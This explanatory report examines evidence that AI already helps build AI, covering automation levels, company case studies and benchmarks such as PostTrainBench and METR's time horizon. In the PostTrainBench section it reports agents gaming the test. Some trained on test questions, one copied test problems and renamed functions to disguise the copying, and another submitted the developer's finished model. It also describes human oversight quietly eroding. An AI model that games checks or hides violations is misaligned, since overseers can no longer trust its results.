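# Will AI systems oversee their own improvement by 2028? Forecasts, and the evidence that AI already helps build AI

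## What it would mean for AI to oversee its own improvement

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of producing new AI models, from choosing ideas to training and testing. People did all of this work for most of the field's history, but AI models now do some of it. AI R&D automation is the transfer of some or all of this work from people to AI systems. Enough automation would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor without people doing the work. Experts disagree about whether this will ever happen, and how soon.

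The mathematician I. J. Good argued in a 1965 paper that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design machines better than itself. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes his conclusion: "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion.'" Good assumed a machine that already surpasses people at everything, so his argument helps little with the present situation, in which AI does some parts of AI development very well and other parts badly.

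The question became practical with the arrival of agents, which are AI models that run code and use tools over many steps to finish a task. Unlike a chatbot, which can suggest a fix for a broken program, an agent can make the fix, run the program, read the new error message and try again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how daily work changed at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Until 2023, its staff wrote code and documents on laptops, as at any other technology company. Starting in 2023, they copied short snippets from chatbots. In 2025, coding agents began to write and edit entire files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and handing hours of work to other agents.

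Participants in the July 2025 Georgetown workshop confirmed that leading companies were already using their best models to help build better ones. By late 2026, outsiders and companies were trying to measure the effect. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. Within two weeks, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), with figures on how coding agents speed up its research.

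### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Its core is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. In pre-training, the network learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and solve problems. Inference means running the finished model for its users.

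Those stages are a poor guide to who does what, because people write experiment code and debug crashes at every one of them. Partly for that reason, the research group Epoch AI decided against sorting the work by stage, and its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) follows the research cycle instead. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations and the tasks in each, which economists use to study automation. Its nearest entry, for computer research scientists, describes tasks too broadly to show what an AI company's staff do. Epoch's list breaks the job into more than sixty tasks in six phases. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) names the phases as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

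To see all six in one example, suppose a team thinks its next model would write better software if trained on longer programming problems.

- Decide: a research lead judges whether the idea deserves scarce computing power ahead of rival ideas.
- Design: a researcher plans a trial on small models, with and without the longer problems, and fixes in advance what score would count as an improvement.
- Build: an engineer writes the training code and assembles the practice problems.
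- Run: someone watches the training run, notices at three in the morning that it has gone wrong, and brings it back to a healthy state.
- Analyze: the team works out why scores rose on long problems and fell on short ones, and whether the rise is real.
- Communicate: a researcher writes a memo telling colleagues what the trial found.

If the results in the memo are encouraging, someone must decide whether to try the method on a much larger model, and the cycle starts again. Each phase also includes more than one kind of work. The "run" phase, for example, includes watching training runs, keeping large computer clusters working, and keeping the public service stable.

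Toner and colleagues divide the same work more simply, into the tasks of research scientists and those of research engineers. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and allocate computing power, while engineers write the code, find the bugs and collect the data. The line is blurry even in their account, since they list interpreting unexpected results as a task for scientists but treat analysing results in general as closer to engineering. This matters for automation because an agent that can produce a table of results may still be unable to tell that the table is wrong.

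### Levels of automation

Epoch gives each task an automation level, a rating from 0 to 5 for how much of it current AI systems do.

| Level | Epoch's label | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | A person occasionally looks something up or polishes a write-up with AI; the work itself stays the same |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
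| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a broad request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

The upper half of the scale is easiest to see in a small emergency, such as a data pipeline stopping one night. A data pipeline is the chain of programs that gathers text, removes junk and passes the rest to the training run.

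At level 3, an engineer sees the alert, suspects a recent change to the junk filter, and asks an agent to search the logs. The agent finds the faulty lines and drafts a repair. The engineer decides the repair is right, fits it into the rest of the code, and restarts the pipeline.

At level 4, the engineer tells the agent in one sentence that the pipeline is down and training needs it by morning. The agent finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, and prepares the restart. The engineer reviews the agent's work, perhaps sends it back once, and approves it.

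At level 5, the agent notices the stoppage, repairs the code and restarts the pipeline while the engineer is asleep. The only record may be a log entry that nobody reads.

The repaired code could be identical in all three cases, but they differ in who made the diagnosis and who accepted the result. An incident that Anthropic describes seems to fall around level 4. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two or three days.

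Epoch rated its sixty-odd tasks by its own judgement, which it calls "quite subjective", and suggests that companies' internal tests could give the ratings a firmer basis. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* nonetheless includes an index built on Epoch's scale.

A rating means little unless we know which task it applies to. Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the move from AI that collaborates to AI that leads as a move towards AI making more consequential decisions, such as where to take research. That holds for tasks in the "decide" phase. But an agent that leads on repairing pipelines decides nothing about research, and a company could reach level 4 on every building and running task while its people still chose every project.

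A rising average also wouldn't reliably show how close AI is to full automation. Epoch points out that some tasks may disappear. For example, AI systems might never need to write a summary memo if they have other ways of passing on what they learned. Future systems might also make progress in ways that look nothing like present research, which a list of what people do now would miss.

### Four claims that sound alike

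The claim that AI is starting to build itself can mean that AI assists the people who do the work, or that it does most of the work while people supervise. It can also mean that an AI system could build its successor unaided, or that AI actually does so and also sets the goals and judges the results. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others, but people often count support for one as support for another.

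Few people still seriously dispute that AI helps people build AI, but they disagree about whether this is significant. Some observers at the Georgetown workshop saw the start of Good's loop, while others saw a better tool, like the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Toner and colleagues use the term "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that speeds up the work, so two people can agree that automation is under way when one is thinking of spell-checking and the other of a laboratory without staff.

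AI doing most of the work under supervision is a much bigger change, but it still leaves people in charge. Anthropic explains the difference through an engineer's career. A new employee gets a specific job, such as fixing an export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and chooses the method. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. AI can take over much of the first two kinds of work while people keep the third. Anthropic considers a future in which people spend their time on the "single-digit fraction" of the work that consists of setting direction, while Claude handles the rest. Measured in hours, such a company would have automated more than nine-tenths of its research, but people would still choose all the problems it worked on.

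Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an ability, that of a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". The term is more commonly used in a looser sense, for a loop in which AI systems are actually building their successors. A definition based on autonomy also has to specify which tasks the system must do without people. Toner and colleagues leave raising money, hiring and buying or renting computers outside the core of AI R&D, so a system could meet the definition while people still paid for its electricity and made its chips.

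Only the last claim, in which AI does the building and also decides what to build and whether the result is good enough, describes AI fully overseeing its own improvement. Overseeing work means choosing its aim and having the authority to accept or reject the result. Even a closed loop need not give AI that authority. In the most automated future that Anthropic describes, AI systems design and refine their own successors in a "virtual lab", and people shift most of their effort to oversight and verification. People would still be responsible for checking the research, at least formally, even though they no longer did it themselves.

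The qualification is there because supervision can weaken without anyone deciding to give it up. Toner and colleagues write that researchers could in principle watch every contribution closely, but that they already struggle to fully understand what current systems produce, and competition leaves them less time to look. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the company's codebase. Part of the judging moved to a machine without anyone at the company having to hand over control. An engineer who approves a hundred repairs a day without reading them is supervising at level 4 under the rubric, but the system is in effect operating at level 5. AI oversight seems more likely to arise this way than through a formal decision, and harder to notice when it does.

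Most available measurements cover the lower-level tasks of AI R&D. Toner and colleagues arrange these tasks as a ladder that runs from engineering through conducting experiments and generating ideas to strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and they warn that evidence about those rungs may appear only shortly before full automation. How quickly AI moves from one rung to the next might give some earlier warning, but the rungs overlap. For example, planning a large software system can be harder than running a simple experiment.

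### What "by 2028" could mean

The deadline is ambiguous too. "By 2028" literally means before 1 January 2028, but many people use it to mean by 31 December 2028. Counting from early December 2026, the literal reading leaves about thirteen months and the looser one about twenty-five. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which falls between the two deadlines.

The extra year matters because AI is improving quickly. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI models can complete reliably, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, has been doubling about every four months. If that continued, it would double three more times in the extra twelve months, an eightfold increase. A forecaster could therefore reasonably think full automation unlikely on the literal reading and likely on the looser one.

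Forecasts also differ in whether they concern a capability or an event. The capability exists once some system could do the job, but the event also requires a company to let the system do it, give it the computing power, and wait for the result. Suppose a company finishes a model in October 2028 that could run the entire research cycle alone, and that designing and training a successor takes six months. The capability would meet the later deadline, but the first AI-built successor would miss it by several months. The gap could be much longer if people chose to delay. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, as Wheatley reports, and a company that took part might keep people in charge even if it had a capable system.

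Either could also happen without the public knowing. Toner and colleagues take seriously a scenario in which AI research speeds up enormously inside companies, with few visible signs until the resulting systems start to operate outside them. Outside inspection has only partly addressed this so far. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A forecast about what AI will be doing by 2028 therefore needs to specify which evidence, observable from outside the company, would settle it.

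## Documented cases of AI improving the systems that train AI

Much of what outsiders know about AI's part in building AI comes from case reports, in which a company describes one job that AI did on the systems the company uses to train or run models. One well-checked case proves that AI can do that job, but it is weak evidence of how often AI succeeds at such jobs, because companies choose what to publish and rarely publish failures. It also can't show what would have happened without the AI. Engineers might have found the same improvement a month later, or an ordinary tool might have found it the same day. Because the companies are mostly describing their own products, it helps to know what the AI started with in each case, what it produced, who checked the result, and what the company compared it with.

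### AlphaEvolve at Google

The most thoroughly documented case is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. The system uses Google's Gemini models to write code, tests the code, and builds on whatever works best (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025, *AlphaEvolve*).

An engineer first supplies a working program, with marks around the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and a scoring function. The scoring function runs any version of the program and returns one or more numbers, with higher numbers being better. The starting program can be crude as long as it runs. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

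1. It picks a program from its database to improve, plus some earlier programs as inspiration.
2. It puts these into a prompt, along with their scores and any background the engineer provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. A Gemini model proposes an edit, specifying which lines to remove and what to put in their place.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, and the scoring function runs the new program.
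5. The new program goes into the database with its score, where a later round may pick it as the one to improve.

The 2025 version used the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash for many suggestions and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. Engineers can run easy tests first, so that only promising candidates reach the longer tests, which can take around 100 hours of computing per candidate. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the top scorers, since a mediocre program may contain an idea that is useful in a later one. Gemini can make many bad suggestions without harm, as long as the scoring function catches them.

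Google used AlphaEvolve on four parts of its computing system. Two involved kernels, small programs that tell a chip how to carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers.

| Task | Starting point | Checks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning work to data-centre machines | The rule already in use | A simulator, recent workloads that the search had not seen, then measurements across all of Google's machines | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
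| Multiplying matrices in Gemini's training | A rule written by experts | Timing on real chips, including matrix sizes that the search had not seen | Kernel 23% faster; Gemini's training time 1% shorter |
| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips | An already highly optimised design | Verification tests and the chip's designers | A simpler circuit, without some unnecessary bits |
| FlashAttention, a kernel common in language models | Low-level code from a compiler | Random inputs, then human experts for all possible inputs | Kernel 32% faster; surrounding code 15% faster |

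The 1% cut in training time is the most direct evidence of AI building AI, because Gemini helped speed up its own training. A chip multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices' dimensions and many details of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that picks good tile sizes. It didn't change the arithmetic, so a bad rule could make the kernel slow but couldn't make its answers wrong.

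A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that shortened training by 1%, the kernel must have accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. A 1% reduction saves one day on a hundred-day training run. That is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it would hardly change the next model's release date.

The saving in engineers' time may have been more important, though it is harder to measure. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve cut the work of optimising the kernel from several months to days. Google DeepMind's public announcement from the same week, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives "weeks of expert effort" instead of months. Both are presumably estimates, since Google is unlikely to have repeated the project without AlphaEvolve.

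The data-centre rule is short enough to write out. When a machine runs out of memory while its processors are half idle, the idle half is useless. Google's scheduler therefore ranks the machines that could take a new task, and AlphaEvolve found this formula for the ranking:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the task would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Other things being equal, the task goes to the machine with the highest score. If the task would use half of each, the machine scores −3. If it would use 90% of the free processor capacity and 10% of the free memory, the machine scores about −10, because plenty of memory would be left with hardly any processor capacity to use alongside it. Google had been using the formula for over a year when it announced AlphaEvolve. The formula recovers capacity across everything Google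 runs, and Google hasn't published how much of the recovered capacity went to AI research.

AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from the chip circuit, the designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. The contribution was real but probably made no difference, because Novikov and colleagues disclose that the standard software used later in the design process independently caught the same improvement. They argue that catching it earlier is still valuable. Case reports seldom include this kind of information, and without it a reader would give AlphaEvolve all the credit.

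A year later, AlphaEvolve was a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Chief scientist Jeff Dean describes one circuit it proposed as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a small store of quickly accessible data. Similar work had taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, which would have been the best sign of whether the feedback loop was getting stronger.

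Like Google, OpenAI uses AI for chip design. The Chinese technology outlet Huxiu (虎嗅) reports in *递归自我改进* (2026) that OpenAI claims improvements of up to about 14% on a combined measure of a chip's power use, performance and area.

In July 2026, Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, explain that customers still have to provide the starting program and the scoring function. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to try nearly 6,000 candidate programs over three weeks and doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines. That gain is far bigger than Google's 1%, probably in part because Google had already spent years tuning Gemini's training. Dmitrii Batkovich, engineering director at the programming tools company JetBrains,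 says that "engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

### Kernels and experiments at Meta

Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that writes kernels. Meta needs too many kernels to tune them all by hand, because its models run on Nvidia chips, AMD chips and several generations of its own MTIA chips, and each combination of chip, model design and operation may need a different kernel.

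An engineer specifies an operation, a chip and a performance target. A language model drafts candidate kernels, and other software compiles them, compares their output with a trusted version and measures their speed. The search continues from the promising ones, often through hundreds of candidates. The language model also gets a diagnosis of why a kernel is slow, for example that it spends most of its time waiting for memory. Public models weren't trained on code for Meta's MTIA chips, so the agent looks up what it needs in the company's internal manuals.

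Meta reports that the new kernels raised training throughput by more than 25% for an advertising model on MTIA chips, and inference throughput by more than 60% for another advertising model on Nvidia chips. It says the kernels took hours to develop instead of weeks. In their research paper on the system, Liao and colleagues (2025) report speedups of up to 17 times over PyTorch, the standard software for programming neural networks. The 60% gain is a better guide to how much AI adds to the work of a good engineering team, because it was measured against a model that already had highly optimised kernels.

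These models choose which advertisements people see, so the case is only indirect evidence about chatbots and coding agents. But one part resembles a self-improvement loop. Meta uses records of KernelEvolve's sessions to train smaller models to write kernels, rewarding them based on the kernels' measured speed. Better models should then produce better kernels and better training records. Meta calls this a "compounding flywheel" but doesn't report how much each round improves on the last.

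Another Meta agent, described in *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026), works on the advertising models themselves. It comes up with hypotheses about them, launches training jobs, debugs the ones that fail, and decides what to try next. The work can last days or weeks. The agent goes dormant while jobs run, and people step in at key strategic decisions. Meta says that in its first production use, the agent's work doubled average accuracy "over baseline" across six models, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how good the baseline was. Still, the agent covers more of the research cycle than a kernel writer does, since it also chooses hypotheses and interprets results.

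### Debugging at OpenAI and Anthropic

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* described the new coding model as the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself", meaning that OpenAI's staff used early versions of the model to help finish the later ones.

Researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns throughout it, and suggest fixes. Codex also built tools for comparing the new model's behaviour with that of earlier models. Engineers used it to improve the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and feeds it information. It helped them find bugs in how the harness presented information to the model and work out why a cache was working poorly. During the launch, it added and removed computing capacity as traffic changed.

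OpenAI reports a "powerful acceleration" of its teams' work but doesn't measure it. It also credits the recent improvements in Codex to research projects that had run for months or years across the company, so the model did not come up with the main ideas behind its own development. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called headlines claiming that Codex had built itself an overstatement, because some other software firms already used AI to manage deployments, debug and handle test results. That seems right as a description of the work, but OpenAI, unlike those firms, was debugging the training of the AI model that was helping it. This is good evidence for the claim above that AI assists the people who build AI, but weak evidence for any stronger claim.

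Anthropic's case of the crashing training jobs, described earlier, is more specific. Claude tested one setting at a time and, once it had a suspected cause, reproduced the crash reliably, which is strong evidence that it had found the right one. It is less clear how typical the case is. Anthropic offers it as an example of the most open-ended tasks, and by its own count Claude succeeded at 76% of those in May 2026. Anthropic doesn't describe any of the others in similar detail.

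In April 2026, Claude also made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. Other companies' software uses Claude through the API, so this work improved Anthropic's product more than the training of its next model. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. That is a little under one fix per working day, a believable pace for someone repairing unfamiliar code.

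Anthropic lists the fixes among jobs that "simply wouldn't have happened otherwise", so Claude did not save it four years of work. Anthropic gained a more reliable service, which it evidently valued at less than four years of an engineer's time. Crediting AI with all the time a human would have needed for such jobs would overstate its contribution.

### Automatic scores, and work that lacks them

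Most of these tasks can be scored automatically. A computer can time a kernel, count errors, or detect that a job has crashed, so an agent can try hundreds of ideas without anyone reading them. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve depends on automatic scoring and cannot handle tasks that require manual experiments. Many decisions in AI research cannot be scored this way. For example, there is no quick test of whether a research programme deserves half of a company's computing power for the next six months.

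A score can also be too general to show an agent what to fix. Engineers at Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had this problem when they moved a new model, GLM-5.3-Flash, onto more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips with limited memory and immature software. An agent running on the related model GLM-5.3 helped the engineers by analysing bottlenecks, proposing changes and writing some of the code. The agent could tell from a reported 20% fall in throughput that something was wrong, but not which part of the system to examine or what to test next.

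Experienced engineers know when to look at a timeline of the system's activity and when to test one component on its own. According to APPSO's *智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM*, a Chinese news report from September 2026, Zhipu's team turned some of that knowledge into tools the agent could use and called the result "dense feedback".

With these tools, the agent found a rounding error that grew as the model processed longer texts. The system divided each long text among several chips and repeatedly merged their results, and each merge added a small inaccuracy. The agent located the problem by comparing the results of running the same calculation in different ways. The fix is now part of Flash Linear Attention, a public software project, so outsiders can inspect it, which is unusual for these cases. The agent also found why data transfers were adding more than 30% to the running time in some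 situations. A piece of code was holding a software lock that the transfers needed.

Throughput rose 3.2-fold in the two weeks between the model's first run on the new chips and when they handled all its traffic. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, credits both the agent and the engineers, and there is no way to separate their contributions. The starting point was also a first version on unfamiliar hardware, which usually leaves plenty of easy improvements.

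The APPSO report's headline calls this Zhipu's first result in recursive self-improvement, but Tang says that real recursive self-improvement is still far off. A recursive loop would have to make the model better at finding the next bottleneck, and Zhipu's agent only made it cheaper and faster to run. AlphaEvolve's kernels likewise made Gemini slightly cheaper to train but no better at finding bottlenecks.

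AI companies also give their models work that can't be reliably scored. During early testing of GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a researcher at OpenAI wanted to know how much more the new model got done per user instruction. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to detect clarifying questions, happy and unhappy replies, and signs of progress, then ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report. OpenAI concluded from the report that users were happier and the agent was getting more done. Errors in these rules would have been harder to notice than errors in a kernel, which tests would catch, because the report would have looked just as convincing. OpenAI does not mention anyone checking the rules against their own reading of the logs.

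## Benchmark tests of machine-learning work

In a benchmark, unlike a collection of case reports, every model attempts the same tasks, and its failures lower its score.

Researchers build a benchmark of AI R&D skill by collecting tasks whose results a program can check and giving each task a computing environment with the necessary files and tools. An agent receives written instructions and often a limit on its time or computing power. When it stops, the program runs the agent's code or compares its answer with a stored one. The score is hard to interpret without a human comparison, which can come from people attempting the same tasks or from people's earlier work.

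A score also depends on the harness around the model. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 Codex Max the same work in two harnesses. It scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7% in an open-source one, hardly better than the score for doing nothing. Some of the progress on any benchmark may therefore come from better harnesses, and a low score can mean that the testers set the model up badly.

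### Repairing code, rerunning papers and entering competitions

SWE-bench gives a model a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, and the model has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's tests. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper, installs whatever the code needs, runs it, and answers questions about the output. OpenAI's MLE-Bench consists of 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The score is the share of contests in which the agent's entry would have earned a medal.

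The figures below come from Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, an essay by a co-founder of Anthropic.

| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Recent best score | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | About 2% (Claude 2, late 2023) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026) | The project's own tests; no human score |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | 21.5% (GPT-4o, September 2024) | 95.5% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025) | The paper's own results; no human score |
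| MLE-Bench | 16.9% (o1, October 2024) | 64.4% (Gemini 3, February 2026) | Medals, which depend on how human entrants did |

SWE-bench and CORE-Bench are saturated, meaning models score so close to the maximum that the benchmarks can no longer separate a good model from a better one. The last few per cent of failures may come from errors in the benchmarks themselves. Clark points out that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, are wrong or ambiguous, and a large set of bug reports like SWE-bench probably has similar flaws.

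Scores on harder tests also approach the maximum quickly. On SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 80.3% in June 2026 and the next-best model 69.2%, according to ai-updates.pages.dev's *AI Benchmark Report* (2026). Epoch AI avoids this limit by combining software benchmarks into an index with no fixed maximum. Fable 5.1 scores 167 on the index and GPT-6 Astra 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. These scores rank the two models but show little about what either can do.

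A CORE-Bench author declared the benchmark solved in December 2025. Rerunning a paper's code still falls far short of doing research, because the code already exists and someone already knows the right output. An agent could get full marks without noticing that a paper's conclusion was wrong.

MLE-Bench has the most useful human comparison of the three, because an agent has to beat many of the people who entered the same Kaggle competitions. But the organisers have already done much of the difficult work by choosing the question, preparing the data and setting the measure of success.

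### Post-training a small model

PostTrainBench is closer to the work of an AI company, because the agent has to train a language model. The agent receives a small base model that has been pre-trained but not post-trained, and has to improve the model's score on a given test. It gets internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, but no starter code or training data. Each agent has 28 jobs, one for each combination of four base models and seven tests, which range from competition mathematics to health advice. For the human comparison, Rank and colleagues use the finished versions released by the models' developers.

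In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. It found about 200,000 training examples and began training on all of them, but the run timed out after nearly six hours, 38% complete. Opus then cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a training run, and tracked down a missing file that was stopping the model from loading. Gemma's score rose from zero to 28.7%, and a last run with 30,000 examples raised it to 37.3%. The whole job took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees. The work was competent apart from the first training run. An experienced engineer would have timed a small batch before committing more than half the time budget to it.

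The overall score is a weighted average of the seven tests, with

weight = 1 ÷ (score of the human-tuned models − score of the base models),

scaled so that the weights add up to 1. A point on a test where human post-training gained little counts for more than a point where it gained a lot. Closing the whole gap on any one test therefore adds the same amount, about 6 points.

The untouched base models score 7.5% overall and the human-tuned ones 51.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first in the paper with 23.2%, closing about 36% of that gap on average. Scores had risen quickly, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 17.1% for Opus 4.5, released two months later. By April 2026, according to Clark, the top agents were reaching 25% to 28%, or up to 47% of the gap.

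Much of this gain was easy to get. Base models often give the right answer in the wrong format, and the checking program marks it wrong. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models scored 18.1% without any training, which accounts for about two-thirds of Opus 4.6's improvement. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. Reaching 50% or more probably requires reinforcement learning (training by rewarding correct answers), learning from a stronger model, or new methods. Even the April scores are within the range that Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach fairly easily. Much stronger models have come out since, so those scores are better read as a minimum for late 2026 than as the current level.

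The agents also tried few different methods. All relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and focused on the data and settings. Only agents running on Claude tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage.

Agents beat the human-tuned models in three cases. The clearest was tool use, where GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google was building a model for general use, while the agent only had to improve its score on one test. The 89% is also somewhat suspect. In several other attempts at the same test, Codex Max trained the model on the test questions, apparently because they were labeled "train" in a public dataset.

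The rules forbid agents to train on test questions or submit a different model. A language model checks each run's code for violations, and a flagged run gets only the base model's score. In an audit of newly tested agents, it flagged 23 violations, 12 of them in Opus 4.6's 84 runs. In one case, Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, making the copying harder to spot. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, submitted the developer's finished model after its own training attempts produced garbage. Rank and colleagues warn that the automated judge misses some violations and flags some legitimate runs, so some of the scores left standing may also be inflated.

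The agent that scored highest also broke the rules most often. A company that let such an agent post-train a real model would need its own way to check whether a higher score meant a better model.

### METR's time horizon

A score of 94% on one benchmark and 28% on another cannot show how far apart two abilities are, because the tasks differ. METR puts tasks on a common scale: how long they take a skilled person. The time horizon is the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

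1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check.
2. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human times and uses an expert's estimate.
3. The agent attempts each task six times. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
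4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's successes and failures against the logarithm of task length.
5. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever the value of β. Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and β is 1. Its chance is then 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour one. METR also publishes the length at which the curve crosses 80%, which in this example is half an hour. An agent with an impressive 50% horizon can thus be reliable only on much shorter work.

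An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do, though people often misread it as the time for which the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks near that length and never solved another third. The human times come from people who were new to the material, so someone who knows the project might need far less than two hours for a two-hour task.

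Clark recounts that the horizon has grown from about 30 seconds with GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 4 minutes with GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes with o1 in 2024 and roughly 6 hours with GPT-5.2 in 2025. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but the recent doubling time is closer to four months. The slower rate multiplies the horizon by a little over three in a year, and the faster rate by eight.

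By then the measurements had become very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR as warning that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR needs failures as well as successes to fit the curve, and the best models were failing few of its tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the human times for many of the long tasks were also guesses.

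A few months later, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. In a statement that Anthropic quotes, METR placed it "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks. METR then added a general warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026, METR published results from a larger suite of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The tasks are more open-ended and much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

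Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. She gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, roughly a working week. By March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative.

#### How far to trust the numbers

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some professionals fail. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all models equally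 would not change the doubling time, but it would matter a great deal for judging whether an agent can do a month-long project. The analysis could not rule out that METR's stronger testers took the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

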